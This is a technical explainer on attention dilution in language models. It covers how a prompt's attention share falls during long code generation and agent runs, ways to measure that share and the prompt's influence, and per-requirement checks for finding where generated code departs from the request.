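# Attention dilution and the loss of the original instruction in long code generation and agent runs

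## How a language model uses its prompt while it writes

As more text enters a language model's context (the text it works from at a given moment), a smaller share of the model's attention goes to its prompt. This is called attention dilution. Researchers have proposed it as the explanation for a common failure of code generators and AI agents, whose output follows the request less closely as it gets longer. It is not yet known whether this explanation is right.

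A small case shows what the failure looks like. Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, reproduce a program by CodeLlama 7B, a code model from 2023, for a task about counting uppercase vowels in a string. The program overlooks the word "uppercase". *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) contains actual code with the same slip, for a version of the task that counts only even positions. The line that matters is this one, where `vowels` holds the five capital letters:

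```
if i % 2 == 0 and s[i].upper() in vowels
```

The call to `.upper()` capitalizes each letter before the comparison, so a lowercase "a" passes. For the string "aBCdEf", the code returns 2 instead of 1. Such errors are hard to spot because the code looks sensible and does something close to what the user wanted.

The model that wrote that line had been extremely compressed, to about 1.58 bits per weight, and its program is about ten lines long, too short for output length to explain the mistake. The symptom alone therefore does not identify dilution as the cause, and it helps to know what attention does before attributing a mistake to it.

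### Tokens, logits and attention

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it processes the whole context and computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks a token (the most likely one, under greedy sampling). The software then appends that token to the context and runs the model again. A piece of code 400 tokens long takes 400 passes. The prompt stays in the context throughout, but by the last pass the context also contains 399 tokens of the model's own code. If an early line declares a useless variable, that line becomes part of the text the model continues from, which Tian and Zhang call error propagation.

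Attention is the part of the computation that moves information between positions. A model consists of a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, the current token supplies a query vector, and every token in the context, the current one included, supplies a key vector and a value vector. The head scores token j by multiplying query and key together (a dot product) and dividing by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. A second softmax then converts the scores sⱼ into attention weights:

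αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the running representation of the current token, and the model computes the logits from that representation after the last layer. (Many papers call the attention scores "logits" too. The word here always means the scores of possible next tokens.)

A head's attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so any weight given to a new token reduces the total left for the others. The prompt's attention share is the sum of αⱼ over the prompt's tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, track this sum for system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a chatbot's context. Each head has its own share at each token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and so 1,024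 shares for each token it writes. Any single figure for "attention to the prompt" therefore depends on which heads the researchers chose and how they averaged the shares.

### A single answer and an agent's run

In single-shot generation, the model writes its whole answer from one prompt, without feedback along the way. All the text after the prompt is the model's own, usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

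An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run the tests. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and results is called the agent's trajectory, and it can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

An agent run differs from single-shot generation in more than length. Much of its text comes from outside the model, including file listings, compiler errors, and documentation that may contain its own instructions. Li and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot's conversation partner can write things unlike anything the model would have produced. The instruction is also no longer a single block, since the system prompt, the user's task and a later correction may be tens of thousands of tokens apart. But an agent gets feedback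 that a single-shot generator does not. A failing test can reveal that the program counts lowercase vowels, thousands of tokens after the model first dropped the requirement.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly. A prompt of k tokens followed by n others then has the share

k / (k + n)

With 200 prompt tokens and 400 generated ones, that comes to 33%. A 2,000-token task inside a 100,000-token trajectory gets 2%.

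Real heads do not spread attention evenly, so let each prompt token score higher than the other tokens by a gap g before softmax. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which multiplies each prompt token's weight relative to the rest by e^g, and the share becomes

k·e^g / (k·e^g + n)

The share is one half when k·e^g equals n, or g = ln(n/k). For the long trajectory, g would have to be ln(49), or about 3.9.

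| Prompt tokens | Other tokens | Share with even attention | Share with g = 3.9 | Gap needed for a 50% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 400 | 33% | 96% | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% | 50% | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 998,000 | 0.2% | 9% | 6.2 |

The required gap grows with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the other text adds only about 0.7 to it. Training can teach a model to produce large gaps where they help it predict text, so no particular length makes dilution inevitable. A head that scores the task description far above everything else can keep most of its attention there through a long program.

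A model that has learned to give the prompt's tokens higher attention scores than other tokens can keep up the prompt's share of attention only up to some length. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the scores stay between fixed bounds, the weight on every token must shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. They also prove that such bounds exist in standard transformers (the architecture behind nearly all language models), because the vocabulary is finite and each layer maps bounded inputs to bounded outputs.

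How far off that length is depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two Gemma models, small open models from Google, and found average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8, with individual heads ranging from 0.1 to 33. A gap of 3.9 fits inside the average. But the spread is a ceiling on g: it corresponds to every prompt token scoring at the top of the range and every other token at the bottom. In that best case, a spread of 5.7 would keep a 2,000-token task at half the attention until roughly 600,000 other tokens had accumulated. No ordinary head is arranged so neatly, and in most of them the real limit presumably comes much sooner. (Spreads may also widen on longer inputs, which would push it back out.)

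### Where the idea comes from

The theory predates the work on code. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the input. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) studied what this means for the seemingly trivial task of deciding whether a string of bits begins with a 1.

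In a simple one-layer model of the task, the first position scores higher than the rest by c, and the model is guaranteed to be correct only if c > log(n − 1). This is the condition from the table with k = 1, which means the first position must hold more than half of the attention. Training only has to make c large enough for the strings in the training set. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000. Models trained on shorter strings put less attention on the first position, and those trained on 10 bits did hardly better than guessing.

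Their remedy multiplies all attention scores by log n, so that the gap grows as fast as needed. With this scaling, models trained at every length solved the task perfectly. The benefit was narrower in English-to-Vietnamese translation. For models that trained on short sentences and then translated long ones, scaling raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no difference when training and test sentences had the same lengths (32.6 without scaling, 32.5 with it).

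Tian and Zhang cite this work to support their finding that code models' attention to the prompt declines, but it supports that finding less strongly than it appears to. Chiang and Cholak demonstrated a failure on inputs longer than those in the training data, and a code model writing 400 tokens is well within the lengths it trained on. The result applies more directly to an agent whose trajectory is longer than most of its model's training examples.

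### Scaling the scores with length

Multiplying attention scores by some function of the context length has since become a common design choice. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained a model of 162 million parameters with a separate learned multiplier for each context length. The learned values were close to a logarithmic curve, which is roughly the correction that Chiang and Cholak had derived. Nakanishi then replaced each score s with a·s·log n, where n is the number of tokens in the whole context and a is learned separately for each head. With this change, a token whose score is higher than another's by g gets n^(a·g) times as much weight, instead of e^g times as much. A token that scores more than 1/a above all others therefore keeps its weight at any context length. Models trained this way on contexts of 1,024 tokens could still retrieve planted facts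 reasonably well from contexts about ten times as long.

Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, report that the Qwen and Llama 4 model families use logarithmic scaling, so a fixed g is a pessimistic assumption for at least some deployed models. But they also found that attention to the 100 most recent tokens still drops quickly under logarithmic scaling as the context grows, and a model in the middle of a line of code needs those tokens. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove for a simplified model that if the multiplier is too strong, each token attends only to itself.

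The plain logarithm is not always the right function either. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, tried different powers of log n. Qwen-7B-Chat, running beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, predicted text best with a power between 2 and 2.5. When they repeated Nakanishi's free-multiplier experiment on a small GPT model, the learned values fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. In their theory, the right power depends on how many competitors score close to the maximum. This suggests that n alone is too crude a measure of the danger. A few thousand tokens of abandoned plans and near-copies of the task could draw more attention away from the prompt than ninety thousand tokens of irrelevant log output that all score low.

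These methods widen the existing gaps between attention scores, whether or not those gaps favour the prompt. If a head already scores recent code above the instruction, a larger multiplier lowers the instruction's share of attention further.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who blame attention dilution for bad code usually combine three claims: that the prompt's share of attention falls, that this fall causes errors, and that restoring the share fixes them.

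The formulas above give only a baseline, so whether the share falls has to be measured. Actual curves can look quite different from that baseline. In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the system prompt's share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas evenly spread attention would have produced a smooth decline.

A fall in attention to the prompt is not enough to show that the fall causes errors. Chiang and Cholak built by hand a transformer for the first-bit task in which the weight on the first position shrinks towards zero as the string grows. Its confidence falls, but it still answers correctly at every length because the value vectors at all other positions contribute nothing. They doubt that training would ever find so clean a solution, so the example shows only that falling attention does not necessarily lead to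 errors. The same may be true in code generation. Once a model has written a line defining `vowels` as the five capitals, that line contains part of the requirement, and later tokens can draw on it without looking back at the prompt. Tian and Zhang present dilution as a hypothesis about errors in their abstract, but state the causal link as a finding in their introduction. Li and colleagues are more careful, and write that they observed only that drift and falling attention occur together.

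The claim about repair is the easiest to test, but also the easiest to read too much into. Boosting the prompt would help even a model that gave "uppercase" too little weight from its very first token, with no later decline. Tian and Zhang's method, Selective Prompt Anchoring, amplifies the difference that chosen prompt tokens make to the logits without changing the attention weights. A gain from it is therefore evidence that the prompt had too little influence, but not that its share of attention had fallen. A failed repair is also ambiguous, because restoring the prompt's share may come too late to undo a wrong line already in the context, even if dilution caused the error.

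## Measuring how much attention the prompt receives

Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can measure the prompt's attention share. The only change needed is to replace the usual fast attention code, which never stores the attention weights, with a slower version that does. Companies that serve closed models do not normally return these weights, and all the traces below come from models that anyone can download.

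The measurement has four steps:

1. Let the model generate an answer, and save the attention weights of every new token.
2. Choose the layers and heads to report. One average hides a lot, so plot the spread across heads as well.
3. In each head, add up the weights on the prompt's tokens and divide by the total weight on all the tokens you are counting.
4. Plot this share against the number of tokens generated, next to the k / (k + n) curve for even attention.

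The last step shows how much of a fall is arithmetic. If s is the measured share, k the number of prompt tokens and n the number of other tokens, then

r = (s / (1 − s)) · (n / k)

is the average weight on a prompt token divided by the average weight on any other token. (With the fixed score gap g used earlier, r is e^g.) Suppose a 200-token prompt has a share of 60% after 100 generated tokens and 30% after 400. The share has halved, but r has risen from 0.75 to 0.86. Each prompt token now gets slightly more weight relative to the code than it did before, and the share fell only because there is more code.

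Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *LaPA²* that if r has a fixed ceiling, like the bounds on scores discussed earlier, the share eventually falls at least as fast as 1/length. A falling share alone therefore reveals little about whether a head still favours the prompt.

### Tokens that collect attention whatever they mean

Most models put a large part of their attention on the first token of the context, whatever that token is, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in all but the two bottom layers, the first token of a 4,096-token input often received more than half of the last token's attention. The first token is usually part of the prompt or a start marker just before it, so adding up attention to the prompt without excluding that token counts this weight as attention to the request.

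The large attention weight on the first token, known as the attention sink, has little to do with the token's meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed dummy token at different positions during training. The dummy drew attention away from the first token when it was placed second, but from about the sixteenth position on, the first token became the sink again. The sink's value vector also varied much less than those of other tokens, which suggests that a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains sinks as a way for heads to avoid mixing too much information from different tokens.

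The simplest treatment is to leave the first token out of both sums:

```
w = attn[layer, head, -1]            # weights of the newest token
share = w[1:k].sum() / w[1:].sum()   # position 0 left out
```

The even-attention curve then becomes (k − 1) / (k − 1 + n). The token still has to stay in the input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* also reports that deleting the start marker from a model trained with one removes the sink and badly damages performance.

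Later tokens can be sinks too. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found that full stops, colons and newlines often receive far more attention than their meaning justifies. This complicates measurements on code, since a Python program has a newline after every line and a colon before every block. Some of the attention that appears to move from the prompt to the program may only be moving to its newlines. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a test that adds up the attention each token receives and flags any token whose total is a large multiple of the average (one of the works it covers uses 1,000). It is safest to plot the prompt's share of attention both with and without the flagged tokens.

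Attention sinks persist in recent designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learned dummy slot meant to absorb the surplus attention. The slot did so in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the slot out of their final model.

### A steady fall in code models

Tian and Zhang measured the prompt's share of attention in five code models from the CodeGen, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families, all from early 2024 or earlier. They used only the last layer, citing earlier findings that deeper layers capture more of a program's long-range structure, and combined its attention heads into one figure. The models wrote solutions to HumanEval, which contains 164 short Python tasks. Tian and Zhang also name LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, but they describe only HumanEval in detail. The prompt's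 share fell gradually over the first 400 generated tokens. The measurements get noisy towards the end because few of the programs are that long.

They do not compare the curves with even attention, so it is unclear whether r fell, held steady or rose. The steepness of the curves is also hard to interpret. Their formula, which they describe as approximate, is printed as normalising over every pair of tokens in the sequence. Each point on the curve would then be a running average over all tokens so far, including the prompt's attention to itself, whereas the four steps above measure only the newest token's attention.

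The choice of method greatly affects the result, as the table shows for a 200-token prompt and a head that spreads its attention evenly. The last column assumes that the first token receives half of the attention and that the analyst counts it as part of the prompt.

| Generated tokens | Newest token only | Running average over all tokens | Newest token, with a sink counted as prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
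| 100 | 67% | 94% | 83% |
| 400 | 33% | 70% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 47% | 58% |

The values fall in all three columns, so the direction of Tian and Zhang's result holds. But a head could give the prompt 70% of its attention after 400 tokens either because it strongly favours the prompt or while having no preference.

As a check, Tian and Zhang replaced attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output logits respond to a tiny change in each input token. Gradients reflect the whole model, including the feed-forward layers that attention weights miss. The prompt's share of the total gradient also fell. But every generated token adds a term to the total, so the prompt's share would shrink even if the output stayed equally sensitive to the prompt.

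### A level share within chatbot replies

Li and colleagues found a different curve, in which attention to the prompt stayed level within each reply and dropped between replies. They tracked a single attention head, the 11th in layer 24 of Llama 2 7B, through 12 conversations. They also say that a model completing one text is technically doing the same thing as a chatbot writing one reply, which implies that attention should also plateau in single-shot generation.

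Tian and Zhang's curves show no such plateau, and neither do those of Yang and colleagues, who used short prefixes to set the sentiment or topic of ordinary prose generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model. The prefix's share of attention fell steadily within a single continuous text and closely followed the curve C/(t + D), where t is the number of tokens generated and C and D are constants.

The choice of head probably explains much of the conflict. If the prompt's share stays level while the text grows, the new tokens must be getting almost no weight from that head. A head that attends to the system prompt and the user's messages, but hardly at all to the chatbot's own reply, would produce the pattern Li and colleagues saw, in which the share stays level while the chatbot writes and drops after each message from the user. They do not report how much weight the user's messages received, so this is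 a guess. An average over the whole last layer would include many other heads, some of which must attend to the most recent code for the model to finish the line it is writing.

The effect of a reply on the prompt's share of attention also depends on how long the context already is. Late in a conversation, one reply adds little. If a 100-token system prompt sits in a 2,000-token conversation, attention spread evenly across tokens gives the prompt 5% at the start of a 150-token reply and 4.7% at the end, which would look level on most plots. A code model starts with only the prompt in its context, so the same 150 tokens make a visible difference. This cannot explain a plateau in the chatbot's first reply, when the context is still short.

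The way attention is counted may also affect the results. A running average would smooth out any sudden drops, and Li and colleagues' sum starts at the first token without correcting for an attention sink, which could help produce a plateau. Attention also varies somewhat with position. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. On average, it followed a 1/t curve out to 2,048 tokens, but it swung about 30% above and below that curve, so a single layer can look level over one stretch and steep over the next. Running the same code tasks and conversations through one model, with one formula, would settle most of these questions.

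Training also affects how much attention the system prompt receives. Li and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had further training on human feedback, gave the system prompt a larger share of attention than the base model did, though that share still declined over the conversation.

### The cone explanation

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the plateaus and drops, based on the observation that the vectors inside a language model tend to lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positive combination of its members.

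They work with a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers or internal normalisation, which uses its final output vector, scaled to length one, as the embedding of the next token. They assume that the system prompt's embeddings lie close to a low-dimensional cone, and that each head's value and output matrices map vectors near the cone to other vectors near it. Attention weights are always positive, so each head adds a positive combination of such vectors to the current one, and the result stays near the cone. The same argument applies to the next layer and then to the next token, so everything the model writes stays in a slightly widened version of the original cone. For example, if the prompt's vectors stray from the cone's subspace by at most 10% of their length and lie within 60° of its axis, the generated ones can stray by about 20%.

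User messages bring in vectors from outside. Li and colleagues prove that if these vectors pointed in random directions in D dimensions, the smallest cone containing them would almost certainly fill the whole space after a little over 4D tokens. For Llama 2 70B, where D is 8,192, that is about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context length. Their second result, which requires less text, is that each new dimension the user's words add to the cone shrinks the system prompt's part of it by roughly a constant factor.

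The theory is weakest in linking cones to attention, because its theorems describe where vectors lie and don't include attention shares. If the model's own words stay in the same narrow cone as the system prompt, an attention head has less to distinguish them by. It would then tend to spread its attention more evenly, so the prompt's share would fall as each reply gets longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not track how vectors are distributed within the cones, and give this as one reason for split-softmax, their method for directly raising the system prompt's share of attention.

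### Whether attention weights explain the output

Even a perfect measurement of the prompt's share of attention would not show whether that share affects the output. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text classifiers that combined a recurrent network with an attention layer. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. Shuffling the weights, or replacing them with a very different set, often produced nearly the same prediction.

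Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing those weights by hand in one example produces a combination that training might never produce. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler classifier. They also found that on some of the datasets, fixed equal weights worked about as well as learned ones. Learned attention contributed little to the predictions on those datasets, so they could not be used to test whether attention explains predictions. Attention can still be one explanation of a prediction even if other explanations also fit.

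The reply shows that attention weights can carry information about how a model reaches its output, but not that a prompt with half the attention has half the influence. There are two reasons to doubt that influence is proportional to attention in a transformer. The first is that a large weight on a tiny value vector has almost no effect. In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed correcting for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to.

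The correction does not help with the second problem, which Xiang calls relay. After the first layer, the vector for a generated token contains information from the prompt. A later token that attends to it picks up that information without giving the prompt any weight. In Pythia-160m, a very small open model, Xiang found that relay accounted for roughly half of the prompt's remaining effect in most layers at the end of the measured text, though the split is imprecise because the direct and relayed parts partly cancel. Neither raw nor corrected attention weights predicted how fast the prompt's effect faded in the fully trained model.

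### Changing the prompt and keeping the answer fixed

A more direct way to measure influence is to mask or change part of the prompt and see what happens to the output. The answer has to stay the same in both runs. If the model wrote freely, the two prompts would soon lead to different programs, and any later difference might come from the programs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) therefore scores each token yₜ of one fixed answer twice, with the same earlier tokens before it:

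δₜ = log p(yₜ | original prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | changed prompt, earlier tokens)

Adding up δₜ over the answer gives the total change in its log probability. Plotting δₜ against t shows where in the answer the changed words matter.

In the vowel-counting task, the change might be to remove "uppercase". Deleting the word would shift the position of everything after it, so it is better to replace it. Tian and Zhang's method replaces the word's embedding with that of a special placeholder token and takes the difference between the logits with the original word and those with the placeholder. Their conference slides call this difference the word's "semantic influence". Tian and Zhang use it to amplify the word during generation, but averaging it over many tasks and plotting it against position would also directly test whether the prompt loses influence as the program grows.

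A low δₜ on such a curve is not always a sign of trouble. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, would be the same with or without "uppercase" in the prompt, so their δₜ is close to zero at any length. δₜ should be large where the code first specifies which letters count. Once the program contains `vowels = "AEIOU"`, the word in the prompt may hardly matter, and a low δₜ is harmless. If the program contains `vowels = "aeiou"` instead, the same low δₜ means that the prompt no longer leads the model to correct the mistake.

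Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how changing the prompt affected the probability of each word in a poem. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100 tokens of verse on each of 1,089 topics, and they then rescored the same words under other prompts. Rewording the request changed each word's probability by 0.010 on average, while replacing it with a request to rate the poem changed it by 0.034. According to their fitted curve, the effect of the rating prompt roughly halved between the 10th token and the 100th, from about 0.041 to 0.020. Part of this drop may have occurred because later words were easier to predict under any prompt, since two probabilities close to one cannot differ by much. The pattern varied by model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between the effects of rewording and replacing the request narrowed but did not close.

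Xiang measured the effect inside the model instead of at the output, by placing two different prompts before the same human-written passage and tracking the difference between the model's internal vectors in the two runs. If attention were spread evenly and tokens in the passage did not relay information from the prompt, this difference would eventually halve each time the passage doubled in length. Beyond the first few layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, it fell by only about a third per doubling. The rate was nearly the same whether the prompts differed by one word or had nothing in common.

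So the prompt's influence fades, but more slowly than the even-attention formula suggests. Attention accounts for part of the fading. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by enough to offset dilution under even attention, the difference in the last layer of Pythia-160m shrank by about 16% per doubling instead of 36%. After an equal boost to a stretch of the passage, it still shrank by about 31%. Attention weights therefore help carry the prompt's influence in this model, even though their size is a poor measure of it.

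These models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages came from Wikipedia and were unrelated to the prompts. In a good model, the influence of an irrelevant prompt should fade. A programming task stays relevant until the last line of code, so its influence might last longer. However, in a small preliminary test, the prompt's influence faded at about the same rate over text that the model had generated from it. Neither Xiang nor Marklová and colleagues tested code, although doing so would take only two passes over a finished program.

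### Newer models and agents

The steady decline that Tian and Zhang reported covers only models from early 2024 and before, and comparable traces for code models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Newer designs also complicate the measurement. In a model with sparse attention, a selector picks which parts of the context a head can attend to, and the rest gets no weight. The prompt's share can then drop to zero in one step, and the even-attention curve should count only the tokens the selector kept.

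*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) measures how agents divide their attention among the system prompt, the user's text and their own earlier answers. Clipping older parts of the history reduced attention to the agent's answers and slightly raised the shares of the other two. Removing the history altogether gave the system prompt a much larger share, but the agent performed far worse because it could no longer use what it had learned earlier in the run.

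## Checking whether the code has left the instruction

A fall in attention to the prompt matters only if the output stops doing what the prompt asked. Benchmark tests are a poor way to detect this because they usually give one result for the whole program. A program can fail because the model did not know the right algorithm or got an index wrong, even if it tried to follow every part of the request. Finding out whether the code still follows the instruction requires checking each requirement separately.

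### One check for each requirement

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the request into requirements that a program either meets or breaks.
2. Write a check for each one. This can be a test that runs the program or a script that inspects its text.
3. For each broken requirement, record the first line that breaks it.
4. Read the code to see whether it attempts the requirement at all.

Take a longer version of the vowel-counting task. The request is for a function `count_upper(s)` that counts the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string (starting from 0), raises a `TypeError` for anything that is not a string, and uses no imports. Suppose a model writes this:

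```
1  def count_upper(s):
2      vowels = "AEIOU"
3      total = 0
4      for i in range(len(s)):
5          if i % 2 == 1 and s[i].upper() in vowels:
6              total += 1
7      return total
```

| Requirement | Check | Result | First line that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defines `count_upper`, which returns a number | `count_upper("AA")` returns an integer | Met | |
| Counts only vowels | `count_upper("BB")` returns 0 | Met | |
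| Counts only uppercase letters | `count_upper("aa")` returns 0 | Broken (returns 1) | 5 |
| Counts only even positions | `count_upper("BA")` returns 0 | Broken (returns 1) | 5 |
| Raises `TypeError` for non-strings | `count_upper(["A"])` raises it | Broken (returns 0) | 4 |
| Uses no imports | The code has no import statement | Met | |

The program meets three of the six requirements and first breaks one on line 4. (A missing type check has no line of its own, so the table gives the first line that uses `s` without one.)

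The inputs need to be chosen carefully because one bug can hide another. The obvious check for the uppercase requirement, `count_upper("a")`, returns the correct answer, 0, only because the program wrongly skips position 0. Similarly, `count_upper(5)` raises a `TypeError` only because `len` does not accept an integer.

The failures also differ in whether they suggest that the model lost an instruction. The condition `i % 2 == 1` is an ordinary bug, since the model clearly tried to select alternate positions and chose the wrong ones. Nothing in the code handles non-strings, so that requirement is the most likely to have been lost. The uppercase failure is harder to classify. The model may have ignored the word "uppercase", or the capitals in `vowels` and the call to `.upper()` could be a clumsy attempt to follow it.

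Putting the same requirement in a much shorter task can settle such cases. If the model still leaves out the type check when the request contains little else, it fails because it doesn't write type checks reliably rather than because it lost the instruction along the way. The δₜ measurement described earlier can also show how much the word "uppercase" influenced line 5.

The lines recorded across many programs can show whether code departs from the request more often as it gets longer. For each stretch of output, we can calculate what fraction of the programs that had met every requirement until then break one there. If dilution causes the errors, this fraction should rise with distance from the prompt. But it could also rise because the requirements that come up late in a program are harder. It is safer to compare the same requirement at different positions, for example by asking for the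 functions of a module in a different order.

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) sorts code requirements into 9 categories and 27 types, which make a useful checklist for splitting up a request.

### Failed programs are longer

Tian and Zhang did not check requirements separately. They compared the average lengths of passed and failed programs on LiveCodeBench, which labels its problems as easy, medium or hard. Failed programs were longer at every level:

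| Difficulty | Passed | Failed | Failed ÷ passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 294 | 418 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 475 | 664 | 1.4 |
| Hard | 400 | 784 | 2.0 |

They take this as a sign that generating more tokens dilutes attention and makes the code less accurate.

In their appendix, they measure length in characters, words (which they equate with tokens) and lines, but they don't specify which unit they use for the comparison by difficulty. Lines are very unlikely, since an easy problem does not take 294 of them. Characters seem more likely than tokens. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, report that correct programs for similar problems averaged 668 characters. Tian and Zhang's overall average of 390 for passed programs is closer to that if it is in characters than if it is in tokens.

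If the unit is characters, the difference in dilution is modest. At about 3.5 characters per token, failed programs for easy tasks were only about 35 tokens longer than passed ones. With a 200-token prompt and evenly spread attention, the prompt's share of attention at the end of the program would be about 70% for passed programs and 63% for failed ones. For hard tasks, the shares would be 64% and 47%.

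Longer programs could also fail more often without any loss of attention, because more code means more chances to make a mistake. If every line had the same 1% chance of containing a fatal error, 26% of 30-line programs and 45% of 60-line programs would fail.

Comparing tasks at the same difficulty level only partly removes the effect of difficulty, because tasks within a level still differ and the harder ones tend to need more code. This may explain why passed programs in Tian and Zhang's figures were shorter for hard tasks than for medium ones. The models presumably solved mostly the hard tasks that had short solutions. The models in the main experiments passed only about 1% to 12% of LiveCodeBench, so the passed programs are a small and unusual selection. The averages also pool several models, so if the weakest models write the longest programs, they will raise the average length of the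 failures at every level.

Length can be a result of failure as well as a cause. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry of Divergence* that failed agent runs were systematically longer than successful ones because of retries, stalls and back-and-forth exchanges. They treat length as a confounding factor and compare the runs turn by turn. A single program may similarly grow longer because the model has no working approach and keeps adding special cases.

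Laban and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the model and the task the same. They had each model attempt each task ten times in multi-turn conversations, then sorted the ten conversations by average response length. On coding tasks, the average score was 55.3% for the shortest fifth and 42.5% for the longest. Differences in task difficulty therefore can't explain the whole link between length and failure. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer responses contain more assumptions, which confuse the model later on. This is a different explanation from dilution.

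A stricter test would take many answers from one model to the same task and count only the text before the first broken requirement in each, because later text cannot have caused the break. Records of this kind are hard to find for long single programs, and most of the newer evidence comes from conversations and agent sessions.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

The main experiment by Laban and colleagues tested what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. They split 600 instructions, covering six kinds of task, into "shards" that each contained one piece of information. In each conversation, the model received either the original instruction, all its shards in one bulleted list, or at most one shard per turn from a simulated user. The experiment used 15 models, with ten attempts at each instruction, and produced more than 200,000 conversations.

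The coding part used 100 Python problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Each conversation ended when the model produced a program that passed the tests or when no shards were left, so a model could have several tries.

Across the six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the shards arrived one at a time. With the bulleted list they stayed at 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Coding suffered somewhat less than the other tasks: averaged over the 15 models, the score fell from 72% to 51%, a drop of about 30%. These were the coding results for three of the strongest models at the time:

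| Model | Original instruction | Bulleted list | One shard at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

Gradual dilution is a poor explanation for these drops. Most of the models were limited to 1,000 tokens per response, so the coding conversations were short compared with agent runs. When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse with two shards, and finer splitting made little further difference. If the amount of text were the main problem, longer conversations should have produced clearly worse results.

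Laban and colleagues propose four causes:

- **Answering too early.** On coding and maths, conversations in which the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9% on average. Those in which the model waited until the last fifth scored 64.4%.
- **Building on wrong answers.** Models kept parts of earlier attempts that later shards had made obsolete. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction.
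- **Neglecting the middle of the conversation.** In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to documents from that turn, but only 8% to those from each of turns 2 and 3.
- **Writing too much.** This is the link between response length and failure described above.

Only the neglect of middle turns resembles attention dilution, and the evidence for it comes from citations in a summarization task. Answering too early can't be forgetting, because the user hasn't yet revealed the missing requirement.

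The researchers also tried repeating the earlier shards, on four tasks including code. GPT-4o scored 93.0% when given the full instruction at once and 59.1% when given one shard at a time. Repeating all the earlier shards at every turn raised the score to 65.3%. Restating everything in a final message raised it to 76.6%, which recovers about half of the loss. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, repeating the shards at every turn recovered 31% of the loss, and the final message recovered 44%. The final message isn't a realistic remedy, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

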